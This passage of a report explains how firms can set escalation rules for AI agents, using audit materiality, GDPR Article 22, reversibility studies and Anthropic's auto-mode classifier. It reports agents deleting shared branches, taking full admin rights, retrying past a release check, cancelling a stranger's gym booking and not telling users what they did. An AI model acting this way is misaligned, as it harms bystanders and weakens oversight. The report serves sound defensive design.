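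The law gives no figure for "significantly". In 2017 a working party of European regulators drafted guidelines that required the effect to be more than trivial, according to the IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*. That threshold is low, and what counts as significant depends mostly on examples. The ICO, the UK regulator, gives some in its draft guidance, *What is ADM?* (2026). A hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency makes significant decisions about them, and so does an insurer's system that sets premiums by analysing drivers' social media posts, but an AI system that summarises a meeting usually does not. Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling* (2026) lists decisions about credit, employment, housing and public services as further examples.

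The same action can be significant for one person and not for another. The ICO gives the example of advertising based on people's behaviour, which may affect children significantly even where it does not affect adults, because children are easier to influence and may not realise someone is selling to them. It also warns that people whose finances are precarious may suffer more from a wrong decision and find it harder to challenge. The cleaner with $500 in the bank would be in that position. A single limit for all recipients will miss such cases unless the firm sets it low enough for the most vulnerable.

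Article 22 works much like an escalation rule. A decision is no longer "solely" automated if a person is meaningfully involved, so an organisation can keep a significant decision out of the article's scope by having someone review it properly. The working party's draft did not count rubber-stamp approval as human involvement, and required the reviewer to consider factors other than the system's recommendation.

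The UK has kept its test for a significant decision but changed the rules that apply to one. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains that on 5 February 2026 new provisions replaced the general prohibition with a more permissive system built on safeguards. The EU has not yet settled its own reform. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of a wider package, but EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from national governments appeared to drop them. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the governments agreed their position on the whole package in October 2026 and that the European Parliament had yet to agree its own.

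The article is too narrow to define high-stakes actions in general. It concerns decisions about people, so it wouldn't normally cover an agent that deletes a company's only copy of its accounts. It probably wouldn't cover the cleaner's missing $400 either, since sending money to the wrong account is a mistake and hardly a decision about her. The firm can still borrow the habit of asking how much an action would matter to the person affected, along with a list of areas, such as jobs and housing, where it usually matters a lot.

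### Asking people where to draw the line

If other people's losses count, the firm might ask those people which actions it should check. The experiment by Christensen and colleagues suggests that a percentage is a poor way to put the question. In it, professional investors each played the manager of a fund that owned 3% of a fictional tool exporter and could change that stake to anywhere between 1% and 5%. The auditor's threshold had little influence on their choice. The researchers also asked them what the threshold should have been.

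On average, the investors suggested $28.6 million, or 9.8% of the company's pre-tax income, which is nearly twice the 5% that auditors commonly use. This is weak evidence that auditors are stricter than investors need them to be, because the average is very close to the midpoint of the answer scale, which ran from $0 to $58 million. Many investors may have had no firm view and settled near the middle.

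Their other answers support that explanation. Investors who saw a threshold of 4% tended to rate it as somewhat too high, yet their own figures averaged 9%. The threshold they saw also seems to have influenced the amount they suggested. Those who saw 4% suggested $26.1 million on average, compared with $31.7 million for those who saw 10%.

In the two follow-up experiments, the researchers asked investors which threshold would most reduce the risk of missing a $5 million error at a company with $100 million of profit. The correct answer was 4%, because the error would exceed a threshold of $4 million but not one of $10 million, which is 10% of profit. Only 44% of the investors in one experiment and 37% in the other chose 4%. Since there were three possible answers, about 33% would have been right by guessing.

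These results come from an online panel whose members self-reported their experience, and the case gave them much less information than they would have at work. However, the researchers excluded people who couldn't answer a question about valuing cash flows or remember which threshold they had seen. If people who passed these checks struggle to tell what errors a percentage threshold would let through, a user who agrees to "escalate anything above 1%" may not realise what the agent can do alone.

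The firm would probably learn more by asking suppliers about particular actions and their consequences. A supplier may have no opinion on what percentage of the firm's revenue should trigger a check, but can say whether someone should phone before the agent changes a bank account, or how long its business could manage without $400. Christensen and colleagues did not test such questions, so the firm should compare the answers with suppliers' complaints once the agent is paying them.

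## Which features make a small action high stakes?

Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money, yet it can cost the firm thousands of dollars. To catch such actions, the firm has to consider the type of action as well as the amount of money involved. Auditors also consider more than the amount, using qualitative factors such as the nine on the SEC's list.

The firm could draw up a similar list of features for its agent. Each feature would be a sign that the loss from a mistake, *L* in the break-even rule, may be much larger than the amount involved. The list is most useful when nobody can estimate *L* directly.

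### Eight features to look for

The table defines eight features that cover most of what rules and guidance for agents are meant to catch. The cases are hypothetical and concern the firm with the payment agent.

| Feature | Definition | Clear case | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to reverse | Nobody can restore what the action changed, or only at a high cost | Deleting the only copy of last year's invoices | Deleting files that a backup keeps for another 30 days |
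| Discloses information | Someone receives information that its owner did not mean them to have | Posting the customer list on a public website | Sending a supplier a spreadsheet that also names other suppliers |
| Crosses a legal or contractual line | The action breaks a law or contract, or commits the firm to a new one | Paying a company that sanctions forbid the firm to pay | Accepting a free trial that renews at $20 a month |
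| Touches a critical system | Many people or other systems depend on what the action changes | Restarting the server that takes customers' orders at midday | Renaming a folder that a monthly report may draw on |
| Affects people who did not ask for it | Someone outside the task bears a cost | Cancelling a stranger's delivery slot to free it for the firm | Taking the last free slot, which someone else may have wanted |
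| Widens the agent's own permissions | The agent can do more afterwards than it could before | Raising its own $500 limit | Keeping a password that a manager gave it for one task |
| Weakens logging or review | People will find it harder to see or check what the agent does | Switching off the payment log | Replacing daily alerts with a weekly summary |
| Hides a failure | The action makes something that went wrong look as if it had gone right | Marking a rejected payment as paid | Retrying a failed payment and reporting only the success |

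Widening permissions, weakening review and hiding failures often do no harm at first, but they matter because they make later mistakes larger or harder to catch. Suppose the finance department stops an average of $2,000 of bad payments a month. If the agent raises its own limit for unreviewed payments so that none of these reach the department, the firm loses about $2,000 a month until someone notices, even though the change costs nothing and anyone with access to the settings could reverse it in a second.

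For this reason or a similar one, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate (a cyber security agency) wrote with five other government agencies, recommends prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges. For most other actions, it recommends controls that depend on the risk.

In August 2026, Australian media reported that an AI agent had harmed someone who was not involved in its task. According to Cyber Daily, a man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his agent to look for a better slot. The agent found that the booking system let any user cancel anyone else's reservation, and tried this on the person at the top of the list, who lost their place. The man asked the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't. ASD (2026) issued a warning the day after the first report, noting that the man had not explicitly approved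 the removal.

The stranger lost a place in a queue but no money, so no payment limit would have caught the action. Booking the last free place would also have affected someone else, but people who use a gym accept that others may book before them, not that others may cancel their bookings. A reasonable way to decide borderline cases is to ask whether the people affected would accept the rule the agent is following.

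### Can anyone undo it?

Reversibility should carry more weight in judging an agent's actions than in judging errors in accounts. A company that publishes a wrong figure can restate it. Investors who traded on the old figure may still have lost money, but everyone has the correct one from then on. If an agent pays a fraudster, or sends an email that a customer then reads, the firm can't undo the action by issuing a correction.

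Ease of correction also has opposite effects in the two fields. If a company could correct a small error cheaply and quickly, the SEC staff think it is unlikely to have a reasonable excuse for leaving the error in its books. If an agent's error could be corrected easily and quickly, that is a reason to let the agent act without asking. The effects differ because the auditor is looking at an error that already exists, while the firm using the agent is deciding whether to risk one.

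Reversibility comes in degrees. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, divide agents' actions into five classes:

- no effect
- restorable
- compensable, meaning that a further action leads to an acceptable result at a known cost
- hard to recover, which takes another person or open-ended effort
- irreversible

In one study of 536 tools that agents can use, 62.1% were labelled "no effect" and 21.5% "irreversible". Among the 203 tools that change something, 57% were irreversible. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls appeared irreversible, but it counted each use of a tool, and agents may use the harmless tools far more often.

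The labels are drafts. Sufi rated 148 of the tools with an AI model's help. The ratings matched the draft labels for only 75 tools, and 67 of the other 73 were rated harder to reverse than in the draft.

An action can be irreversible even if it has an undo button. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly: somebody must have a complete record of it, the agent or whoever it acts for must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. The gym agent could remove a stranger from the list but not add them back, although the gym's staff perhaps could.

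Undoing an action can also do new damage. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent's edit to a file, followed by a colleague's change to a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased both the agent's edit and the colleague's work. Merging the versions kept the colleague's work but could not resolve cases where both had changed the same line.

The same action may be reversible on one computer and not on another. Waghmare and Sufi also closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text from an editor with formatting was lost in all three. An agent that closes a tab might therefore destroy an hour's writing or nothing, and the tool's name, "close tab", doesn't indicate which.

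Many actions are reversible at a cost. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, score each action from 0 to 1 by how well someone could reverse it. If the agent can only compensate for the action, for example by cancelling a booking and paying a fee, the score is:

score = confidence in the label × (1 − share lost)

At full confidence, a cancellation that loses 10% scores 0.9 for reversibility, and one that loses 30% scores 0.7. The system refuses any action that scores below 0.8. A plan with several steps gets the score of its least reversible step. This is better than averaging the steps, because a plan with nine fully reversible steps and one irreversible step would average 0.9 and pass.

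*Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if the cost of compensating for it is prohibitive. Whether a cost is prohibitive depends on who pays it. The firm could easily replace the cleaner's lost $400, but she might not be able to.

Other actions are reversible only if someone notices them in time. Suppose an agent mistakenly deletes a folder, the backup lasts seven days, and the firm reads the agent's log every 28 days. If the mistake is equally likely to happen on any day, the firm has a one in four chance of finding it before the backup expires. If the firm read the log weekly, it would find the mistake in time to restore the folder.

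Kang and colleagues give credit for conditional reversibility only if the condition holds when the agent acts. That is sensible, but it doesn't help if the deadline for reversing the action passes before anyone learns of the mistake.

Firms can't rely on agents to mention such mistakes. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents that had received incomplete information from their tools. The agents acted more often when the action was reversible. In one set-up, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of those cases. If the firm lets its agent act alone because an action is reversible, its software should automatically report the action to a person.

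Disclosure is the hardest effect to reverse because nobody can make readers forget what they have read. Waghmare and Sufi classify any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the agent can delete the message afterwards.

### How the features compare with the SEC's factors

The SEC staff wrote their nine factors for errors in accounts. The matches in this table between those factors and the actions of AI agents are original to this report, and some are open to dispute.

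| SEC factor | Closest feature of an action | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| The item can be measured precisely, or is an estimate | None | Guesswork makes an agent's mistake more likely, not more harmful. |
| The error masks a change in earnings or another trend | Hides a failure | Good. An agent could delete error reports so that a rising failure rate looks flat. |
| It hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations | Hides a failure | Good. An agent could record a late task as on time. |
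| It turns a loss into income, or the reverse | Hides a failure | Partial. One edit can turn a failed test into a pass, but few actions have a dividing line as clear as zero. |
| It concerns a part of the business that plays a significant role | Touches a critical system | Good. In both cases a small part matters because of what depends on it. |
| It affects compliance with regulation | Crosses a legal or contractual line | Good. |
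| It affects compliance with a loan or other contract | Crosses a legal or contractual line | Good. |
| It increases managers' pay | Widens the agent's own permissions | Partial. Both changes favour whoever makes them, but an agent has no salary. |
| It conceals an unlawful transaction | Hides a failure; crosses a legal or contractual line | Good. |

Precision is the only SEC factor with no counterpart among the features of actions, and two others have only partial counterparts. Four features of actions are missing from the SEC's nine factors: difficulty of reversal, disclosure, effects on people who did not ask for the action, and weaker logging or review. The SEC's factors mostly concern readers whom a figure might mislead, but an agent can also harm people who never read anything it wrote, like the stranger on the gym's waiting list.

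Weaker review has a parallel elsewhere in American law. According to the SEC's bulletin, listed companies must maintain internal controls over how they record transactions, and this duty doesn't depend on materiality. The firm could likewise forbid its agent to switch off the payment log, however small the logged payments are.

### How Claude Code draws the line

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, originally asked users to approve most commands. In March 2026 the company described an alternative called auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, checks actions instead of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, harmless operations such as reading files skip this check, and the classifier blocks any other action that breaks a rule unless the user has clearly authorised it.

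After a block, the agent often finds a safer route by itself, so not every block is an escalation. The agent may also ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking a person.

The company started with more than twenty default rules in four groups:

- Destroying data or sending it outside the organisation, for example by deleting cloud storage in bulk.
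- Weakening security, which includes disabling logging and changing the agent's own permission settings.
- Trusting things without good reason, such as running code from an outside source, searching for passwords that might work, or sending data to a service the user never mentioned.
- Bypassing review or affecting other people, for example by changing a job that someone else started.

These groups cover most of the eight features, but none covers laws or contracts. A coding agent may seldom need a rule about those, but the payment firm would have to add one.

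Anthropic illustrates the rules with incidents adapted from its internal records. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work on a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and ran a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user wrote "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been a colleague's. When a check stopped a software release, an agent retried with an option that skipped the check.

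In the branch and job incidents, the user's request was vague and the agent guessed the missing details. Agents can also make mistakes when the request is clear. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that was told to set up read-only access to billing but chose a role with full administrative control over the entire cloud account. With that role, someone who only needed to look at a bill could delete everything the company keeps there. In another session, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of the company's computing system and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.

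Anthropic chose these incidents to explain a product it sells, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. The classifier also makes mistakes.

Auditors treat a manager's intent as evidence of whether an error matters, but Anthropic doesn't use an agent's motives this way. It distinguishes four reasons for a dangerous action, and blocks the action whether the reason is too much initiative, an honest mistake, hidden instructions from an attacker, or a goal of the agent's own. The classifier that decides whether to block an action doesn't see the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to make a bad decision.

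The default rule on bypassing review has also changed. In March, uploading changes straight to a project's main version was one example of bypassing review. By November, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, agents could do this by default, although they still could not approve their own proposed changes. Teams differ in how much review they expect, so any default will be too strict for some and too loose for others.

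### The same upload to two destinations

Suppose an agent uploads a 200-line program to a repository, an online store for a project's files and their history. The upload is routine if the repository is private and belongs to the agent's own team. The same command can also upload the program to a public repository, where anyone can copy it within minutes and deleting it later won't retrieve the copies.

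Anthropic therefore has the classifier check whether the destination is public, private or trusted before an upload runs. In one incident, an agent failed to save a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The agent treated this as a second attempt at the same task, but it would have given the report different readers.

The stakes also depend on the content. Under Anthropic's rules, a private repository is an acceptable place for confidential code but not for passwords or personal data. Publishing code is harmless if it belongs to a public project. A rule needs to cover both content and destination, because checking only the destination would block ordinary work on public projects, and checking only the content would miss confidential code sent to the wrong place.

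An agent could also change the repository's address before it uploads anything. The address is a single setting, much like a supplier's bank details. Editing it discloses nothing, but every later upload goes to the new address. Auto mode blocks this edit unless the user has named the new address.

Anthropic has the classifier assume that a repository is private unless its host and name, or something earlier in the conversation, indicate otherwise. This avoids many needless blocks, but it could let confidential code reach a public repository with an uninformative name.

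### Does a long list make everything high-stakes?

Almost any action has at least one of the eight features if we interpret them broadly. Every email discloses something that the sender can't take back once someone has read it, and every purchase creates a contract. ASD's guidance asks for human approval where a mistake would have serious consequences, and the examples that Cybersecurity Dive quotes include "network egress", or sending data out of a network, which, taken literally, would cover opening a web page.

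Critics made the same complaint about the SEC's nine factors, and a similar calculation applies to these eight features. If each one, interpreted broadly, applied independently to 10% of harmless actions, 57% of those actions (1 − 0.9⁸) would have at least one feature. Reviewing only the flagged actions might then save the payment firm too little work to be worthwhile.

Rules based on reversibility alone seem to interrupt a lot of harmless work. Waghmare and Sufi took 770 test tasks that an agent had completed successfully, with no attack involved, and worked out when a rule based mainly on their classes would have made the agent stop and ask. Only 119 of the tasks, about 15%, would have run without interruption.

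Kang and colleagues tested six AI models on three kinds of customer service and blocked every action that scored too low for reversibility. Average results improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and service. For one model, the average score on retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure only completed tasks, so some of the blocked actions may have been worth blocking for the harm it prevented. But a customer who wants to return a product needs the agent to take an action, whether or not anyone can reverse it.

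One way to flag fewer harmless actions is to require more than one feature. Under the same assumptions, 19% of harmless actions would have two or more of the eight features, and 4% would have three or more. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because features tend to occur together. For example, an email to an outsider is both a disclosure and hard to reverse. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, by Huang and Zhou, combines reversibility with impact (how much damage a mistake would do). Under this framework, a payment reminder is irreversible but low in impact, so it can be sent without approval.

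However, strictly requiring two features would miss some serious actions. An agent that raises its own payment limit discloses nothing, breaks no contract and can easily change the limit back. Only one feature clearly applies to this action, but that should be enough to make it high stakes.

The other reply is to grade the features. Anthropic used a scale from 0 to 10 to study harm in its users' sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, because the user could fully reverse it and it affected nothing else. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Under ASD's guidance, other AI agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and high-stakes actions also need a person's approval.

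Anthropic also grades its rules by whether a user can override them. In auto mode, sending sensitive data outside the organisation is blocked even if the user asks for it. Users can override most other blocks by specifically requesting the action. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise an agent to overwrite a project's shared history, but an instruction to overwrite it on a particular branch does. The action is no less harmful with the specific instruction, but a person has already made the decision that the agent would otherwise have escalated.

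If the rules are graded, a long list of restricted actions need not cause many interruptions. By November 2026, Anthropic's documentation listed more than forty kinds of action that auto mode blocks by default. Anthropic had reported in August that only about 10% of sessions since mid-May at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, had included a block. That figure doesn't measure whether the classifier blocked the right actions.

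Huang and Zhou warn that categories that are too coarse block safe actions, while very fine ones make the classifier hard to maintain. The payment firm could keep its list short by always escalating actions with some features and escalating others only when the harm would be serious. Its agent has little reason to change its own permissions, switch off logs or disguise failures while paying suppliers, so escalating every such action would cause few interruptions. But the agent sends emails and makes purchases all day, so for disclosure, contracts and reversibility the firm should also require a sign of serious harm, such as personal data, a long commitment or a recipient it has never dealt with.

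## When do many small actions add up to a high-stakes one?

A $450 payment to a new supplier is below the payment agent's $500 limit, and losing the money would do the firm little harm. But if the agent makes forty such payments in a month, the supplier receives $18,000 that nobody at the firm approved. A rule that considers one action at a time will miss this, and so will usage data that count single tool calls, as Anthropic's do. Auditors have the same problem with small errors, so their standards require aggregation, which means judging small items by their combined effect.

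### Judging errors alone and together

Under the SEC's 1999 bulletin, a company and its auditor first judge each error by itself. They then add up the errors that affect each subtotal and total in the accounts and consider whether any of those figures is materially wrong. Auditors allow for small errors when they set performance materiality, but they still have to add up the ones they find.

Some errors, such as a misleading note about a lawsuit, have no amount to add. The FRC still requires auditors to judge these errors together. It suggests that auditors consider whether the errors are persistent or widespread, and whether several concern the same matter. Three vague notes about one lawsuit could mislead readers about it, even if each note alone would do little harm.

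In practice, auditors seem to be more lenient about accumulated small errors than about single large ones. In *The Disposition of Audit-Detected Misstatements*, Braun (2001) gave hypothetical cases to 155 audit partners and managers. They were more likely to leave a material amount uncorrected when it consisted of several small errors than when it was one large error. The client's relative fees made no difference, but its financial health did. If experienced auditors are more likely to accept a material amount when it is split into small errors, a busy finance department probably is too, so the firm should have software add up the amounts.

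### Errors that cancel out

Auditors who add errors together must decide whether opposite errors cancel. The SEC staff, like the FRC, hold that materially overstated revenue makes the accounts misleading even if an equal overstatement of expenses leaves profit correct. If the payment firm invented $1.2 million of sales and $1.2 million of costs, its revenue would appear 10% higher, which would mislead an investor looking for a growing business.

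The rules are looser for errors within one account. The FRC accepts that offsetting them may be appropriate, once the auditor has considered the risk of further undetected errors. The SEC staff urge particular care when a company offsets an error in an estimate against an error in something it can measure precisely, because the size of the error in the estimate is uncertain. The PCAOB also warns about managers who respond to an auditor's findings by identifying new errors in the opposite direction. The auditor should find out why nobody noticed those errors earlier.

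Offsetting has helped conceal serious fraud. *Offsetting Misstatements* (Messier and Schmidt, 2018) recounts the SEC's finding that managers at the American company Waste Management secretly used one-off gains to erase about $490 million of expenses and old errors.

Messier and Schmidt also tested how 143 experienced German auditors handle offsetting errors. Each auditor saw two errors that each exceeded overall materiality but nearly cancelled out. When the errors were in different accounts and the client did not object to correcting them, 22 of 23 auditors required full correction. When an important client pressed them to leave the errors alone, 17 of 23 did. When both errors were in the same account, 68% required full correction with or without pressure.

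Experience did not protect auditors from the pressure. Each year of experience raised the odds of full correction by 18% when the pressure was absent, but lowered them by 15% when it was present. This decline almost disappeared in a smaller follow-up that left out the client's importance to the auditor. The groups were small, but the results suggest that people use whatever discretion a rule on offsetting gives them.

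### Errors that build up over years

Small errors can also add up across years. Suppose the payment firm rents a warehouse and each year records $30,000 less rent than it owes. Its expenses are too low by $30,000 every year, while the unrecorded debt grows:

| Year | Error in that year's expenses | Error in the debt at the end of the year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 2 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
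| 3 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| 4 | $30,000 | $120,000 |

Accountants had two ways of measuring such an error. The "rollover" method counts only the part that arose in the current year, so the error is $30,000 every year and never reaches overall materiality of $100,000. The "iron curtain" method counts the total error in the year-end balance sheet, the list of what the company owns and owes, so the error reaches $120,000 in the fourth year and exceeds the limit.

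The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) describes companies that relied on the rollover method until the accumulated error was too large to correct in one year without distorting that year's profit. Some then proposed leaving the error in their accounts forever.

The iron curtain method can miss a different kind of error, one in the current year's profit. Suppose the firm records year five's rent correctly and also enters the missing $120,000 as an expense of that year. The balance sheet is now right, so the iron curtain method finds no error. The rollover method does, because including rent from four earlier years makes year five's profit $120,000 too low.

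The SEC staff therefore require companies to measure the error both ways and correct the accounts if either result is material. If the firm corrects everything in year four, $90,000 of the added expense belongs to earlier years. That is below $100,000, so the firm may be able to record the whole correction in year four. If it waits until year five, $120,000 belongs to earlier years, and it would normally have to correct those years' figures instead, even though the error was immaterial in each of them. It can do so the next time it publishes those figures, without amending the old reports.

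The FRC also warns that old errors can add up to a material amount, but it accepts different ways of evaluating them and does not require both methods.

The choice of method affects what auditors decide. Nelson, Smith and Palmrose (2005), in *The Effect of Quantitative Materiality Approach on Auditors' Adjustment Decisions*, showed auditors a summary of errors in one of two formats their firm used, giving either the total error at the end of the year or only the current year's part. Auditors were more likely to require a correction when the format made the error look larger, and this held when the researchers varied the error's size, precision and effect on income. The researchers recommended requiring a correction whenever an error was material under either method, as the SEC staff did the following year.

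A person reviewing an agent's payments could be just as sensitive to the format. A request to approve "$450 for cleaning supplies" looks routine, but "$450, bringing this new supplier's total to $5,400 this month" gives the reviewer a reason to look closer. The firm should show both the payment and the running total.

### Keeping errors small on purpose

Someone who knows the threshold can plan to stay below it. The PCAOB notes that a system managers have developed for calculating an immaterial error may be evidence of a motive. An auditor who learns of deliberate errors may have to reassess the risk of the audit, do different tests, or consider resigning. The auditor must tell the audit committee about an illegal error even when other errors offset it.

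If managers aim for particular results, reported profits should bunch just above the target. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found that unusually few companies reported small losses or small falls in profit, and unusually many reported small profits or small rises. The natural explanation is that companies just short of the target found a way to reach it. They could have done this by changing their accounts or through operating decisions, such as postponing repairs.

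Durtschi and Easton disputed this in 2005 and 2009. They argued that the pattern came largely from how researchers had chosen their samples and adjusted profits for company size, and showed that it vanished under other choices. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that these other choices had hidden a real pattern. Durtschi and Easton had used profit bands of the same dollar width for all companies, although the typical company was worth about $2 billion in the largest quarter of the sample and $7.5 million in the smallest. When Burgstahler and Chuk matched the bands to company size, the gap below zero reappeared in the three larger quarters, but the evidence for the smallest quarter was inconclusive.

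Burgstahler was defending his own finding, but other evidence supports him. Degiannakis and colleagues reached the same conclusion using a test that does not depend on the width of the bands. Burgstahler and Chuk cite research by Gilliam and colleagues, who found that the gap at zero disappeared after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that tightened the rules on company accounts. The statistical choices had not changed, so they cannot easily explain the disappearance. The result also means that the 1997 pattern may not describe American companies well since the Act.

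These thresholds are profit targets, not auditors' materiality limits, but the payment firm can run a similar test on its own $500 limit. If invoices between $450 and $500 become much more common after the firm introduces the limit, someone may be deliberately keeping invoices under it. The firm needs the comparison with earlier invoices because ordinary prices such as $499 are also common in that range. The test can't show which invoices are dishonest, since some suppliers may have split their bills just to get paid faster.

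### Stopping the twelfth payment

The firm could catch the forty payments with a running limit, where software adds each new action to earlier ones before the agent takes it. Suppose the limit is $5,000 per supplier per month, counting only payments that no person has reviewed. Eleven payments of $450 come to $4,950. The twelfth would bring the total to $5,400, so the software pauses it and asks a person to review it. If the supplier is fake, the firm loses up to $4,950 instead of $18,000.

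The firm may never recover the first eleven payments, so it should set the running limit at an amount it can afford to lose.

Auditors add up errors, while the running limit adds up payments, most of which are probably correct. Adding up payments still makes sense because all forty would be wrong if the supplier were fake. Suppose there is a 1% chance of this, and a perfect review costs $5. The expected loss on one payment is $4.50, so checking it isn't worthwhile under the break-even rule. The expected loss on all forty is $180, which one $5 check of the supplier could prevent.

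A check just before the twelfth payment can protect only the remaining 29 payments, which total $13,050, so its expected saving is $130.50. That is still well above the check's $5 cost, but if the firm knew that forty payments were coming, it would do better to check the supplier before the first one. The running limit is for cases in which the firm did not know how many were coming.

### What to add together

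A limit per supplier would not stop a fraudster who set up four suppliers and billed each of them for ten payments of $450. Each supplier would receive $4,500. Every way of grouping actions has a similar gap:

| Group by | What this catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Forty payments to one supplier | Ten payments to each of four suppliers with the same owner |
| Purpose | Buying a $4,000 machine as ten $400 parts from different shops | Parts with misleading descriptions |
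| System | Thirty small edits that together rewrite a price list | One harmful edit to each of thirty systems |
| Time | A burst of 300 payments in an hour | A steady trickle over a year |

The firm can keep several running totals at once, just as an auditor counts an error towards every subtotal it affects. Its software can count a payment towards more than one total and escalate it if any total passes its own limit. If the four suppliers share a bank account, a limit per account would stop the twelfth payment even though no supplier had reached $5,000.

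The harm may also come from something the payments have in common. The PCAOB tells auditors not to assume that an error is an isolated occurrence. If the agent misreads a standard discount clause and overpays 2,000 invoices a month by $3 each, the firm loses $6,000 a month, but each payment looks normal and no supplier's total stands out. The agent should escalate the first payment that relies on its reading of the clause, because one answer from a person would settle all 2,000 cases.

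The firm can add up people as well as money. If an agent sends 100 emails that each reveal the addresses of 30 different customers, the total is 3,000 people.

The firm also needs a rule for refunds. Suppose the fake supplier has received $4,950 and sends a $4,500 credit note, which is a promise to reduce a later bill. If the software subtracted the $4,500 from the running total, the agent could make ten more payments before anyone looked. A refund should reduce the total only when the money is back in the firm's account, and a refund from one supplier should not reduce the total for another.

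### When to start again from zero

If the total resets on the first of each month, the agent can make eleven payments on 31 March and eleven more on 1 April, and the supplier receives $9,900 in two days. A total covering the previous 30 days prevents this, but a patient fraudster could take $4,950 every 30 days, or $59,400 over twelve periods.

This is the same weakness as in the rollover method, since each period looks acceptable by itself, and the solution can be similar. Alongside the 30-day limit, the firm could cap total payments to the supplier at $20,000 between human reviews. At eleven payments per period, the total would be $19,800 after four periods, and the next payment would be stopped because it would exceed the cap.

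A review should reset both totals to zero, but only if the reviewer checked the supplier's record and not just the latest invoice. If the person reviewing the 12th payment confirms that the supplier is genuine and the totals reset, the agent next stops at the 24th payment and then at the 36th, for a total of three escalations. If the monthly total kept running instead, the agent would have to ask about every payment from the 12th to the 40th, for a total of 29. A new session alone should never reset the totals.

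### Counting across several agents

Suppose the firm has four payment agents, each with its own running limit of $5,000 per supplier. Each could make ten payments of $450 to the same supplier, which would again receive $18,000 without a check. The firm should therefore keep one total per supplier in the payment system that includes every agent's payments.

The timing of the count also matters. Suppose a supplier has received $4,500, and two agents check the total at the same time. Each calculates that its $450 payment would bring the total to $4,950, so both go ahead and the supplier ends up with $5,400. To prevent this, the system should reserve each payment's amount as part of the check and release it if the payment fails.

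Different agents may also each do one part of something harmful. One adds a new supplier, another marks the supplier as trusted, and a third pays its invoices. These actions can't sensibly be added up, but the FRC's approach to errors without amounts still helps because all three concern the same matter. The firm could escalate particular combinations, such as a payment within a week of a change to the supplier's bank details, whichever agents were involved.

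### When the group is too wide

Any action becomes part of something large if the group is wide enough. The firm's agent pays out $600,000 a month. If each payment was $300 and the $5,000 limit applied to their combined total, the seventeenth payment would push the total over the limit. Unless the total was reset after each review, a person would have to review 1,984 of the month's 2,000 payments. Raising the limit to $700,000 would stop the needless escalations, but then the $18,000 paid to the fake supplier would not trigger a review either.

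A better approach is to group actions only if one mistake or one dishonest person could make all of them wrong, or if their harm would fall on the same party. Forty payments to one supplier meet this test, but payments to hundreds of unrelated suppliers usually don't. If 1% of those payments are wrong, the firm loses about $6,000 a month, but a person looking at the monthly total won't learn which ones to stop. The firm would learn more by checking a sample afterwards.

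Even a sensible group can need more than one limit. A courier company that sends the firm $8,000 of small bills every month would exceed the $5,000 limit every month, so the firm might allow it $10,000 based on last year's bills. If the courier's bank details change, the firm should return it to the limit for new suppliers until someone confirms the change. Otherwise, a fraudster who takes over the account also gets the higher limit.

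A few causes, such as an attacker who controls the agent or a faulty software update, could make every payment wrong. For these, the firm does need a limit on the agent's total payments, which it should base on the usual total. The agent pays out about $20,000 on an average day, so the firm could pause all payments if the day's total passed $60,000. The total would rarely get that high by chance, and the person who responded would investigate the agent itself instead of approving the next invoice.

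## How well do people and models pick out high-stakes actions?

An escalation rule relies on a model or a person recognising that an action is high-stakes, and on whoever receives it noticing if it is wrong. Studies from 2026 suggest that AI models are fairly good at recognising dangerous actions but worse at telling whether the user wanted them. People who approve actions one after another miss many of the bad ones.

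### Scoring the risk of an action

In its February 2026 study of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. It also had its AI model, Claude, score each call's risk from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm), then averaged the scores within clusters of similar calls. The average was 4.8 for moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory, 4.4 for retrieving patients' medical records, 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications, and 1.7 for sending meeting reminders.

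A cluster's average score can hide a single high-stakes action. Suppose the payment agent's 2,000 monthly payments form one cluster. If 1,999 score 2 and a $40,000 payment scores 10, the cluster averages 2.004. Anthropic also left out clusters with too few calls or customers, so the most unusual actions don't appear.

Scoring calls one at a time also misses harm that builds up across calls, as with the forty $450 payments to a fake supplier. Anthropic could not always tell whether a call was real, and several of the riskiest clusters appear to have been security tests.

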